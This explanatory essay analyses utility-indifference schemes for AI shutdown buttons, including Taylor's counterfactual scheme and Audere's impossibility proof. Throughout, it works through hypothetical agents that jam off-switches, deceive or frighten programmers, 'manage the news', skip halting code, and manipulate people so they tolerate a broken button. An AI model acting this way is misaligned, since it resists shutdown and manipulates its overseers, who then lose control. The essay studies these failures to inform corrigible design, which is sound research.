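# Causal-counterfactual utility indifference and its two problems

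## What a shutdown button must do, and how the first indifference scheme fails

Utility indifference is a way to design an artificial agent's goals so that the agent gains nothing by making its own shutdown more or less likely. Armstrong proposed it in *Utility indifference* (2010). In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave it a simple formal setting, in which one button switches the agent from its normal work to shutting down, and found that their version fails in two ways. Causal-counterfactual utility indifference is a later attempt to solve the same problem. Jessica Taylor analysed it in a forum post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016), and found two different failures: the agent accepts bad bets, and it has a reason to stop people from resisting when the button fails.

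### Why an agent resists its off-switch

The agents in this literature are expected utility maximisers. A utility function gives every outcome a score. For each available action, the agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. The usual reason for modelling agents this way is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising some utility function. The forum post *Why you must maximize expected utility* explains the theorem.

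Suppose a robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody switches it off in the corridor. Leaving the switch alone gives it an expected score of 0.9. Jamming the switch first gives it 1, if jamming doesn't interfere with the delivery, so the robot jams it even though its utility function contains no term for survival. As Stuart Russell puts it, in a line quoted in Hudson (2025), *Corrigibility Transformation*, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Writing a shutdown routine into the robot's code doesn't help for long. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that an agent that can edit its own code, and can see that the routine will stop it from delivering coffee, has the same reason to delete the routine as to jam the switch.

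Simple patches tend to replace one problem with another. Hudson gives a small grid world in which an agent heads for a target and must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. The agent can disable these requests by pressing a button elsewhere on the grid. By default, the agent walks to the target and refuses any request. If the designer penalises refusal, the best route includes a detour to the button. If the designer rewards acceptance instead, the agent does best by triggering requests on purpose.

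The scope of the general argument is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, so it won't necessarily stay on just because doing so serves one of them. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is going badly, and an agent that cares what people want could act on that evidence. Thorstad disputes the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that will shut down when catastrophe threatens, and the objection has some force against that claim. It is less useful to a designer, because the button is meant for cases where the designer got the goals wrong, and an agent that already gives human wishes their proper weight has little need for one.

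### Three steps and five requirements

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. They study a small part of this property using a model with three steps. The agent first takes an action, a1. It then observes whether the button has been pressed, and perhaps other things too. Last, it takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down. Let B be the event that the button is pressed and "not B" the event that it isn't. The probability of B can depend on a1, which causes problems because the agent could use a1 to lie to the programmers or barricade the button.

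The programmers supply two utility functions, Ua for normal work and Ub for shutting down. (They are UN and US in the 2015 paper.) Ua is a first attempt to describe what the programmers want, and it may contain mistakes. Soares and colleagues take Ub as given, though they admit it would be hard to write. For example, an agent constructing a building could hurt people nearby if it let go of all its heavy machinery at once.

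The task is to combine Ua and Ub into a single utility function U that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the agent reason to shut down if the button goes down.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent the button from going down.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself, or to get somebody else to press it.
4. U gives it reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
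5. In all other respects the agent maximises Ua.

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to score the outcome by Ua if the button stays up and by Ub if it goes down, but they have no common scale. Adding 100 to every score under Ub makes a great deal of difference to an agent that might end up under either function, even though it makes none to an agent that follows Ub alone.

Suppose that normal work is worth 80, a clean shutdown is worth 10, and the button will be pressed with probability one half. The agent's expected utility is 45. If misleading the programmers would reduce the value of normal work to 75 but cut the chance of a press to one in ten, the agent would expect 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 10 = 68.5, so it misleads them. Now raise the value of a clean shutdown to 200. Leaving the programmers alone gives an expected utility of 140, while raising the chance of a press to nine in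 ten, with the same loss of 5 from normal work, gives 187.5, so the agent tries to get the button pressed. If it can't reach the button, it may do harm on purpose so that somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues prove in general that a low enough shutdown value gives the agent a reason to carry out any manipulation of this kind that makes a press less likely, and a high enough value does the same for any that makes a press more likely.

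With the numbers above, neither manoeuvre benefits the agent if a clean shutdown is worth between 68.75 and 81.25, and this range narrows towards exactly 80 as manipulation uses up less utility. Aiming for 80 is unreliable because the programmers may not know the figure when they build the agent, and the figure can change. For example, an agent that starts the day exactly balanced and then wins the lottery gains a good reason to prevent its button from being pressed.

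### The compensating term

Armstrong proposed making the correction part of the utility function, so that it changes as the agent's expectations change. His later post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, uses the example of a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks that money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. The donor will be indifferent to switching to Oxfam if somebody else would then give the malaria charity £9 a day. The donor values £10 to Oxfam as much as £1 to the malaria charity, so the extra £9 makes up for the loss.

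In Armstrong's 2010 report, a guard sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning on humanity. An ordinary AI would deal with the guard or the explosives before doing anything suspicious. Armstrong therefore changes the AI's utility function. In worlds where the charge goes off, he subtracts the utility that the AI would expect in those worlds and adds the utility that it would expect in worlds with the same history where the charge fails. The AI's expected utility is then the same in both cases. A random event has to determine whether the charge goes off, and Armstrong recommends something like a quantum measurement, partly because the probability then stays fixed, and partly because the calculation can run into zero divided by zero if the AI works out in advance that the charge is certain to go off.

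Soares and colleagues adapt this to the button, and they condition on the press itself instead of on a separate random event. In their conditional scheme, U equals Ua if the button stays up and Ub + f(a1) if it goes down, where

f(a1) = E[Ua | not B; a1] − E[Ub | B; a1].

Here E[Ua | not B; a1] is the score that the agent expects under Ua, given that it takes action a1 and the button stays up. The first half of f pays the agent what it would have expected without a press. The second half takes away what it expects to get from shutting down. The effect on the first action follows in two lines:

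E[U | not B; a1] = E[Ua | not B; a1]

E[U | B; a1] = E[Ub | B; a1] + f(a1) = E[Ua | not B; a1]

For any given a1, the agent's expected utility is the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the probability of a press doesn't affect its choice. It picks the a1 that maximises E[Ua | not B; a1] and won't give up any of that quantity to make a press more or less likely. The f term doesn't interfere with shutting down either. By the time the agent chooses a2, a1 is fixed, so f(a1) is a constant and can't change which a2 scores best. After a press, the agent therefore acts on Ub alone.

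This scheme still has a flaw. When the agent chooses a1, it acts exactly like a Ua maximiser that is certain the button will stay up. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) rejects the plan of giving an AI the false belief that nobody will ever press the button, partly because false beliefs in a very capable system could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. The conditional scheme produces the same behaviour as that false belief without changing what the agent believes.

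### Managing the news

Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 under Ua if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either just watch the toss or first build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, the button is independent of the coin. Heads then has probability one half given that the button stays up, and the score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads. Heads is then certain given that the button stays up, and the score is 10, so the agent builds the arm.

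The coin is still fair, so half the time it lands tails and the agent shuts down. But the scheme scores those cases as highly as the cases with no press, and the agent has arranged for the button to go unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". The agent arranges for a press after bad luck because the scheme then scores outcomes as if the bad luck could not happen. This gives the agent a reason to use the arm, which violates the requirement that it have no reason to cause a press.

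The reverse case violates the requirement that the agent have no incentive to prevent a button press. If somebody else has installed an arm that presses the button on heads, then "not B" implies tails, so the agent scores 0 and can get back to 5 by removing the arm. Programmers who would shut the system down on seeing something that Ua rates as very good news play the same role as this arm, so the agent has a reason to change them. An agent that wants the button pressed but can't reach it could commit itself to destructive behaviour whenever things go less than ideally, so that frightened humans press it.

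The fault lies in scoring Ua *given that* the button stays up, not in the compensating term. Arbital describes a scheme that has the same fault without that term. It adds the two utilities in fixed proportions, say 0.75 of the expected Ua given no press and 0.25 of the expected Ub given a press. Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth. The agent resolves to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and the Ua part of its score then covers only worlds in which the asteroid missed.

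### A machine that will not stop

The second failure concerns what the agent builds. Suppose it is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. It can include code that brings the machines to a safe halt when the button goes down, or leave the code out and save some time. The saving is worth 1 under Ua. If the button does go down, machines that keep running cost 50 under Ub. With round numbers for the rest:

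| First action | Expected Ua if the button stays up | Expected Ub if it goes down | f | Total if it goes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the halting code | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Leave it out | 101 | 10 | 91 | 101 |

Leaving the code out lowers Ub by 50, and f rises by 51 to compensate, so the agent gains 1 even if people press the button and the machines keep running. The result would be the same if the loss were five million, because f subtracts whatever the agent expects under Ub, which cancels any damage there. The agent would treat its own code the same way, and would not accept the slightest inconvenience to keep its own ability to shut down. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, trace both this problem and the one with the coin to the agent planning as if no shutdown instruction could come, which leaves it unprepared for one.

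Soares and colleagues thought this failure was the harder one to fix, because the cancelling is what produces indifference. They also suspected that their requirements conflict here. A true Ua maximiser would leave the code out, so an agent that otherwise maximises Ua but also ensures that its successors can shut down must give up some Ua. Nobody had specified how much. Setting no limit would not work, because the agent might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

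### Conditioning and intervening

The coin example depends on the difference between learning that something is true and making it true. A silent smoke alarm is good evidence that the kitchen is not on fire. Taking the battery out also silences the alarm, but it has no effect on whether there is a fire. Conditioning on silence means asking how likely a fire is among the occasions when the alarm is silent, while intervening means asking how likely a fire would be if somebody silenced the alarm regardless of what was happening in the kitchen. The intervention is written do(silent). Carey and Everitt formally define an intervention as replacing the rule that normally sets the variable with a constant, leaving every other rule alone, and working out what follows. The variable no longer depends on its usual causes, but it keeps its effects.

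With the arm in place, the probability of heads given not B is 1, but under do(not B) it is still one half, because holding the button up by force doesn't affect the coin. An agent that scored Ua under do(not B) would rate watching and building the arm equally, at 5, so it wouldn't build the arm if doing so lowered that score at all.

Soares and colleagues noted the similarity to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. David Lewis accused that theory in 1981 of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggested that replacing conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the first failure, and left the details to later work. Taylor's post considers one such scheme, which scores Ua under do(not B) and Ub under do(B).

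Armstrong's own version, which uses a separate random event, was not an obvious solution. In his 2015 paper, the shutdown signal travels along a wire, and a very rare event can block it. Soares and colleagues credit this version with avoiding the failure over successors, but Armstrong claims less. He concedes that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now, and calls this a feature of the setup. The agent also behaves as if the signal could never get through, although it nearly always does, and Soares and colleagues remark that an agent acting on such odds will take bad gambles.

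## Building the scheme with a causal counterfactual

Taylor posted the counterfactual scheme on 26 May 2016. Taylor and Chris Olah had already worked out a rule for pursuing a goal while ignoring one way of influencing it. The scheme combines that rule with Armstrong's idea of building a counterfactual from a random event that the agent can't affect.

### Ignoring one channel of influence

Olah had the original idea for the rule, and Taylor helped to formalise it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Their opening example is an AI that maximises a reward signal computed by a program, which the AI could rewrite to raise the signal. They want the AI to pursue a high signal but get no credit for increases that come from changing the program. With a shutdown button, the effect to ignore is the agent's influence on whether the button is pressed.

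Applying the rule starts with a guess at how the agent will behave, which may be a random mixture of actions. This guess determines the probability of a press. The rule then scores each action with that probability held fixed, as if nothing the agent did could change it. The guess is a solution if every action it includes gets the highest score. Such a solution is a fixed point because the behaviour produces the same probability that makes it optimal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists, provided the agent may randomise.

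Olah and Taylor's small example has four actions. The score is the number of paperclips if the button stays up, and a measure of how cleanly the agent shut down if the button goes down.

| Action | What happens to the button | Score if it stays up | Score if it goes down | Score at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Stays up | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Goes down | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
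| Make ten paperclips | People press it | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Destroy the button, make nine paperclips | Stays up | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

The only solution to this game is for the agent to toss a fair coin to choose between making ten paperclips and shutting down at once. If it simply makes the paperclips, people press the button, and with the press held fixed the agent would have done better to shut down at once. If it simply shuts down, the button stays up, and it would have done better to make paperclips. The rule is meant to leave the agent with no reason to press the button or destroy it, and the coin toss achieves this.

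However, the coin makes this agent shut down whenever nobody has pressed the button and make paperclips whenever somebody has. The rule gives the agent a score of 5, but its actual score is always 0. A comment under the post makes the same point about a game in which the ignored variable always matches the agent's action.

In a longer version with ten rounds, people press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. One solution is for the agent to stop after seven paperclips half the time and after eight the other half. Another is to stop after seven half the time and otherwise make all ten, continuing after the press. With the chance of a press held at one half, a round is worth half a point whether the agent spends it working or switched off, so the rule scores these policies equally. Taylor looked for a rule that would stop the agent from working after a press, but couldn't find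 one that the agent would choose to keep.

The rule also needs a definition of what it means to suppose that the button stays up. Arbital shows that if the agent conditions on the button staying up and must settle on one plan, it can keep switching between two plans forever. In the asteroid example, the asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent might start by putting the chance of a press at 10%. If it resolves to press if and only if the asteroid hits, it can treat the chance of a hit as 10% too. But that plan makes a press 99% likely, and the better plan is then to press if and only if the asteroid misses. This second plan lowers the apparent chance of a hit to 1%, but it also lowers the real chance of a press to 1%, so the agent switches back to the first plan. Olah and Taylor's actual proposal therefore uses do(), which cuts the link between the asteroid and the button,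 so that neither plan appears to help.

In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Armstrong tried a simpler method that avoids the search for a fixed point. It fixes the chance of a press in advance, using a stand-in for the agent's behaviour. One comment objects that a stand-in acting at random might never give people a reason to press the button. The real agent would then be confident that the button won't be pressed, and wouldn't check it. Another comment, three years later, points out that the agent could enter a lottery and press the button if it loses. This is managing the news again, and it works because Armstrong cut the link from the agent's action to the chance of a press, but not the link from the agent's luck to the press.

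### A die that the agent can't see

Formally, do(not B) cuts the button off from its causes. To give this a physical meaning, Taylor uses a device from Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015). The designer picks a random event X that the AI can't influence, such as a chaotic process or the recorded but unrevealed result of a past one, and makes the relevant outcome depend on it. If X = 1 means that the AI's utility function changes, the counterfactual in which it doesn't change is X = 0. The designer can make X = 1 almost certain, as long as X = 0 remains possible. *Forum Digest* (2015), a summary of work on the same forum, describes an oracle built this way, which on rare occasions gives no output and otherwise predicts what would have happened if it had given none.

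Soares replied to Armstrong that this amounts to causal decision theory, which rates an action only by its effects and therefore gives answers that many people in this field reject. Armstrong answered that he meant the causal counterfactual for events outside the agent, such as a button press, and not for the agent's own choices. Taylor also limits it to outside events.

In Taylor's version, the random event is a roll of a three-sided die, X, and the button can move only at one set time, t.

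- With a very small probability ε, X = a, and a hidden mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes it.
- Also with probability ε, X = b, and a hidden mechanism pulls the button down even if nobody touches it.
- With the remaining probability, 1 − 2ε, X = ∅, and the button works normally.

The AI can see the button but not the die. Its utility function is

U = q[X=a]Ua + (1−q)[X=b]Ub

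where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. An outcome in which the button works normally scores 0, whatever else happens in it. The expected score of an action is therefore

E[U] = ε(q E[Ua | X=a] + (1−q) E[Ub | X=b]).

Nothing in the world influences the die, and the die influences the world only through the button. Supposing that X = a is thus the same as supposing that something outside the world holds the button up, which is do(not B). In the same way, X = b stands for do(B), and so

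E[U] = ε(q E[Ua | do(not B)] + (1−q) E[Ub | do(B)]).

The factor ε multiplies every action's score equally, so its size doesn't affect the choice. But Paul Christiano, commenting on Armstrong's post, argues that if such a probability is too small, supposing that the event has happened can lead an agent to strange beliefs about what kind of world it is in.

Ordinary presses happen when X = ∅, a case this agent doesn't care about, but it obeys them because it can't tell which case it is in. When the button goes down, the agent knows that X isn't a. X is almost certainly ∅, but the agent's actions affect its score only if X = b, so it acts to maximise Ub. If the button stays up, the same reasoning leads it to maximise Ua.

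The mechanisms must be hidden from the agent because an agent that learned that X = ∅ would have no reason to do anything, including shutting down. The agent must also be unable to influence the die, as Armstrong required. If Ua and Ub take positive values, every outcome with X = ∅ scores worse than the alternatives, so an agent that could load the die would load it to avoid X = ∅.

### Choosing the weight q

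Before time t, the agent maximises an average of the two utility functions, weighted by q. Taylor takes q = 1/2 for the analysis, so the two functions count equally.

With q very close to 1, the agent acts before t almost as a Ua maximiser would if the button could not go down. Taylor calls this a variant of utility indifference, and it is the conditional scheme with do(not B) in place of "given not B". Even a tiny weight on Ub makes the agent shut down after a press, because Ub is then the only part of the score it can still affect. At q = 1, Ub would have no weight, and the agent would have no reason to respond to the button.

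The scheme reproduces Olah and Taylor's rule if q is the actual chance that the button stays up. (Taylor's post uses the chance of a press instead, which looks like a slip, since q multiplies Ua.) The chance that the button stays up depends on what the agent does, which in turn depends on q, so the designer has to find a value of q that equals the resulting chance.

A choice of q means little until someone fixes a scale for the two functions. Multiplying Ub by ten has the same effect on the agent as multiplying the ratio of (1−q) to q by ten. Adding a constant to Ub affected the agent's choices in the naive combination, but it doesn't here, because the constant has the same weight whatever the agent does.

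### What the scheme gets right

The agent gains nothing by pushing the button or guarding it, for example with a robot arm or a barricade. Its actions matter only when X = a or X = b, and in both cases a hidden mechanism has already determined the button's final state.

The same goes for the arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. When X = a and the coin lands tails, the arm pushes but the button doesn't move, so the agent gets the utility Ua assigns to tails. Its expected Ua is therefore 5 with or without the arm.

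The scheme can also discourage the agent from building machines that will not stop. In the construction example, leaving out the halting code raises expected Ua from 100 to 101 and lowers expected Ub from 60 to 10. At q = 1/2, including the code scores 80 and leaving it out scores 55.5, so the agent includes it. At q = 0.99, the scores are 99.6 and 100.09, so the agent leaves it out. The agent's choice changes at q = 50/51, or about 0.98. Because the scheme doesn't cancel losses under Ub, a large enough loss there will always outweigh a small gain under Ua, which was never true of the conditional scheme. But the designer has to choose q without knowing what trade-offs the agent will face, and values close to 1, which keep the agent most faithful to its normal work, give the least protection.

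A lower q has its own drawback. Taylor predicts that at q = 1/2 the agent will gather resources before time t and put off important decisions until afterwards, because it will soon learn which utility function to serve. Suppose committing its steel to a factory now is worth 100 under Ua and nothing under Ub, while waiting is worth 95 under whichever function turns out to apply. At q = 1/2 committing scores 50 and waiting scores 95, so the agent would wait even if the real chance of a press were one in a million, because the calculation doesn't use the real chance. At q = 0.99 it would commit, by 99 to 95.

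*Forum Digest* lists a design by Armstrong that would lead to similar hoarding. The agent will learn tomorrow whether to pursue some goal or its opposite, so until then it values only resources that would be useful for either goal. Taylor's agent need not hoard to that extent, since a well-written Ub would penalize a large stock of half-finished machinery as a hazard.

### Compensation at the moment of the press

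Another way to stop an agent from managing the news is to keep the compensating term but change when the calculation happens. A commenter described this approach in 2025 under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who helped write the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*.

Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge, and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice, elsewhere in the city, carries a transmitter with a button. If the button goes down, Bob's radio tells him to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes so that he still expects to earn the same amount. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral at that moment, he gets an extra £10. Bob therefore has no reason to care whether the button is pressed.

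The calculation uses Bob's position and the traffic at the moment of the press, so he can't use the button to escape bad luck. If he gets stuck and then tricks Alice into pressing it, the payment reflects what he could expect to earn while stuck. The same applies to the coin. If an arm presses the button on tails, the agent gets only the value of tails, so its expected value before the toss stays at 5. The button doesn't have to calculate anything, because the designer can write the whole schedule of payments into Bob's utility function at the start.

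The commenter describes a side effect of Bob's indifference. Suppose Bob could prepare for Alice pressing the button by taking a route that is one minute longer but passes close to both places. He won't spend even a second on this, since the payment would make up for any delay if she pressed it. An agent under Taylor's scheme would take the longer route at q = 1/2 if it saved more than one minute on the way to the cathedral, but at q = 0.99 it would have to save more than 99 minutes.

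The commenter claims that this fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two utility functions at any moment without giving the AI a reason to control the switch, and wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares present the problem as open. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider rescaling the two functions so that the AI expects the same utility from each, but object that this works only until the AI's prospects change. They say that cleverer proposals amount to making the AI believe nobody can ever press the button, and that such an AI would manage the news by terrifying its users after every setback. In a footnote, they say only that they have seen this failure in some proposals.

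That argument defeats the conditional scheme, but it doesn't apply to Bob, who gains nothing by frightening Alice when the traffic is bad. The commenter is right about the problem as they state it. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want an AI that keeps the switching code when it can rewrite itself and installs the same button on every robot it builds. Bob acts as if the radio will never go off, so an agent like him would not spend even a second giving a button to a robot it was building.

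Another reader in the same thread asks what Yudkowsky and Soares think of a later proposal by John Wentworth. Their argument seems at first to rule it out, but Wentworth contends that it doesn't, because his proposal uses do() where the failed schemes use conditional probabilities.

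## Testing the scheme: bad bets and suppressed resistance

Taylor tests the counterfactual scheme in two situations, and the agent handles both badly. The post gives no numbers for either, so the figures for them below are illustrative. In both situations, people try to push the button with probability 0.1, whatever the die shows. The die holds the button up with probability ε = 0.001 and pulls it down with the same probability.

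### A ticket on a failed push

A bookmaker offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if people push the button and it stays up. That can happen only when X = a, so the chance is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and the ticket is worth 0.0001. If Ua values money and Ub doesn't, the agent will pay up to 0.10 for it. Suppose it pays 0.09:

| What happens | Chance | Change in the agent's money | Does it affect the score? |
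|---|---|---|---|
| X = a and people push | 0.0001 | +0.91 | Yes |
| X = a and nobody pushes | 0.0009 | −0.09 | Yes |
| X = b | 0.001 | −0.09 | No, because Ub ignores money |
| X = ∅ | 0.998 | −0.09 | No, because every outcome scores 0 |

When X = a, people push one time in ten, so the agent expects 0.1 × 0.91 − 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.01 from each ticket. Over all four rows it loses almost 0.09 per ticket, but it loses nothing by its own scoring because nearly all the losses fall where X = ∅, so the bookmaker can keep selling it tickets until it runs out of money.

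The agent correctly estimates that the ticket has a 0.0001 chance of paying, but it bets as if it were sure that a hidden mechanism is at work. This is why Taylor puts "believe" in quotation marks.

Changing the details doesn't help much. If Ub valued money as much as Ua does, the agent would still pay up to 0.05 at q = 1/2. Raising ε makes the ticket more valuable without changing what the agent will pay, so the agent overpays by less. But at ε = 0.1 it still pays up to ten times too much, and one button push in ten now has no effect.

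If the bet were on the button alone, the agent's losses could all fall in worlds where it has shut down and has no use for money, which a designer might not mind. Because this ticket also depends on the push, it loses money mostly in worlds where nobody touches the button and the agent carries on with its normal work.

An earlier form of the problem appeared two years before Taylor's post. So8res (2014), in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, opened a forum discussion of the ideas in the 2015 paper. (So8res is Nate Soares's forum name.) The discussion produced a scheme that also scored Ua under do(not B) and Ub under do(B), and So8res asked readers to find flaws in it. Armstrong found one. Suppose the button is certain to be pressed, and somebody offers the agent a bet that takes 1 from it under Ua and returns 2 if the button is not pressed. The agent scores Ua under do(not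 B), where it receives the 2, so it accepts the bet and loses 1 every time.

So8res replied that the agent's choice depends on the terms of the deal. If the 2 depends on whether people physically press the button, the agent can refuse, because holding the button up by intervention doesn't change what people do. If it depends on the button's state, the agent accepts. The agent cares about the world where people press and the button stays up anyway, so anyone can exploit it by promising great things in that world. One repair would make the agent act as if nobody could observe the button and respond to it, but So8res thought this would be very hard to set up. Armstrong considered a rule against deals that exist only because of a quirk in the agent's algorithm, but found it too rigid.

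Somebody raised the bad-bets objection again in response to a later design, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, and someone replied that it was "not necessarily a deal-breaker", since corrigible agents will probably be inefficient in some ways. Some inefficiency does seem acceptable in exchange for an off-switch if the agent is merely slow or overcautious. It is harder to accept in an agent that will hand over everything it owns to anyone who knows how it works.

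### Could any indifferent agent bet sanely?

Bad bets would be easier to accept if they were unavoidable, and there is an argument that they are. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, posted on the forum LessWrong, 2 May 2023) proves that two attractive conditions conflict. The proof concerns a utility function U and an event, such as a button press, that the agent should be indifferent to.

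- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action has a higher expected U than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

Weak indifference is meant to stop the agent from giving up utility to make the event more or less likely. If an action is better whether or not the event happens, the only possible reason to reject it is that it changes the event's probability.

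In the proof, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can bet on either but must send its bet by courier to one of the two countries. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. He is also a persuasive pacifist, so the king of whichever country he visits will probably surrender. The agent has four options, named by destination and then by bet, so NS means sending the courier to Northland with a bet on Southland.

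| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| NS | 10% | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| SS | 90% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| SN | 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

NN and NS have the same effect on the war, so sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer NS to NN. But SS is better than NS by 0.1 whoever wins, so weak indifference requires it to prefer SS to NS. Sane pure bets then requires it to prefer SN to SS, and weak indifference requires it to prefer NN to SN, which makes its preferences circular.

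A comment under *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* translates the story into shutdown terms. A Northland victory means the agent stays on. Going to Northland means behaving in a way that alarms people and makes them likely to press the shutdown button. A bet on Northland is a factory that would be expensive to wind down, and a bet on Southland is work that people can interrupt without losing anything.

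The proof assumes only that the agent's preferences are not circular and that U gives different values to at least two outcomes, which is enough to construct four options with the same pattern. The two conditions must hold in every situation the agent could face, but an agent might satisfy both for years if nobody offered it the wrong set of options.

Audere also considers a possibly more natural definition of indifference, under which the agent is indifferent between two actions if their expected U is equal given the event and equal given its absence. This leads to the same result. Suppose A has higher expected U than B in both cases, and let C be an action that has the same expected U as A in each case but makes the event as likely as B does. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers C to B. Since it is indifferent between A and C, it must also prefer A to B, as weak indifference requires.

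The conditional scheme satisfies weak indifference, so it has to fail on bets. Audere gives an example in which the agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in a year. It can place a bet in a sealed container that stays shut for 364 days, so the bet can't influence whether anyone presses the button. The agent will accept a bet that creates one extra paperclip if the button stays up and destroys a million if it goes down, however likely a press is.

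Whether the proof covers Taylor's agent depends on the meaning of "given". Suppose a random draw is worth 0, 5 or 10 under Ua, with equal chances. The agent can build an arm that presses the button only if the draw is 0, so the average draw is 0 with a press and 7.5 without one. If it instead builds an arm that presses on 0 or 5, the averages are 2.5 and 10. Both averages are higher with the second arm, although neither arm affects the draw. Weak indifference therefore requires the agent to prefer the second arm even if building it loses 1 more unit of utility, which is managing the news. Taylor's agent sees no benefit in either arm and would choose the one that loses less. It violates weak indifference as Audere defines it, so the proof doesn't strictly apply.

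This exemption is narrow, though. If weak indifference uses do() instead of "given", the preferences in the war story still form a circle, because the payoffs depend only on who wins and on the courier's fee, so the numbers stay the same. Taylor's agent satisfies this revised condition, provided that U stands for whichever of Ua and Ub is in force, since an action that is better under both do(not B) and do(B) has a higher weighted average for any q between 0 and 1. The agent must therefore make bad bets somewhere. For example, let a Northland victory stand for the button staying up. At q = 1/2 the agent scores NN at 0.5 and NS at 0.4, although NN is really worth 0.1 and NS 0.8. Olah and Taylor's rule, which requires q to match the real chance, does no better, because its only solution here is to toss a fair coin between NN and SS, the two worst options.

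Several commenters questioned whether the conditions are desirable. One pointed out that the agent could toss a coin between NS and SN, which has an expected U of 0.8 and favours neither country. This is a good answer for this particular set of options, but an expected utility maximiser values a coin toss at the average of the two options, so it can't rank the toss above both of them. The preferences among the original four options also remain circular.

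Another commenter suggested that the agent should care only about what happens while its switch is on, and should make no contingency plans for after a press. Audere replied that such an agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button. This reply is weaker if money really is useless to the agent after a press, but that weakness doesn't apply to Taylor's ticket, which costs the agent money while it is still switched on.

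A more serious objection concerns an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence. It can run careful trials, or it can release a virus that works sooner and also makes everybody love the AI. Nobody is likely to press the button in either case, so sane pure bets requires the AI to release the virus. The virus keeps the chance of a press low by changing the people who would press the button, which is a good reason not to want the condition in full. However, this objection doesn't justify buying the ticket. The commenter preferred a weighted sum of Ua under do(not B) and Ub under do(B), which seemed to handle every counterexample they had met. This sum is Taylor's formula, to which the ticket is a counterexample.

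Audere leaves open whether the shutdown problem can be solved, but concludes that a solution should break one of the conditions in a clear and limited way, so that any loss stays within known bounds. Taylor's agent has no such bounds on its losses, because losses where X = ∅ don't affect its score, however large they are.

### Suppressing resistance

Taylor credits the other problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky. If people push the button and nothing happens, they will try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. Suppose undisturbed work is worth 100 under Ua, and bombs reduce this to 20. When X = a, people push with probability 0.1 and then attack, so the agent expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. If it can manipulate people in advance so that they won't resist, and doing so lowers Ua by 3, it expects 97. It therefore manipulates them, and would do so for any loss below 8.

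A failed push happens about once in 10,000 runs, but the agent manipulates people in every run. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers about it, whereas Taylor's agent gains by making sure that people tolerate a broken button.

The designer might try to prevent this by having Ub penalise manipulation. The agent gains 5 under Ua, so at q = 1/2 any penalty above 5 makes manipulating in advance a net loss in expectation. At q = 0.99 the penalty has to exceed 495. But the agent can wait until the set time t has passed. If the button is still up, the agent then follows Ua alone. It can then talk people out of an attack if there is time, so the penalty will only have delayed the manipulation.

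By then the agent also has strong evidence that there is nobody to dissuade, since a button that stays up has probably not been pushed. The chance that people push and the button stays up is 0.0001, and the chance that nobody pushes and it stays up is 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.8991. By ordinary updating, the probability of a push is therefore 0.0001/0.8992, or about 0.01%. The agent still acts as if it were 10%, because it considers only the case where X = a, and in that case the button stays up whether or not anyone pushes. Unless it can observe directly whether anyone pushed, it will give up as much as 8 units of utility to prevent an attack whose actual expected loss is about 0.009.

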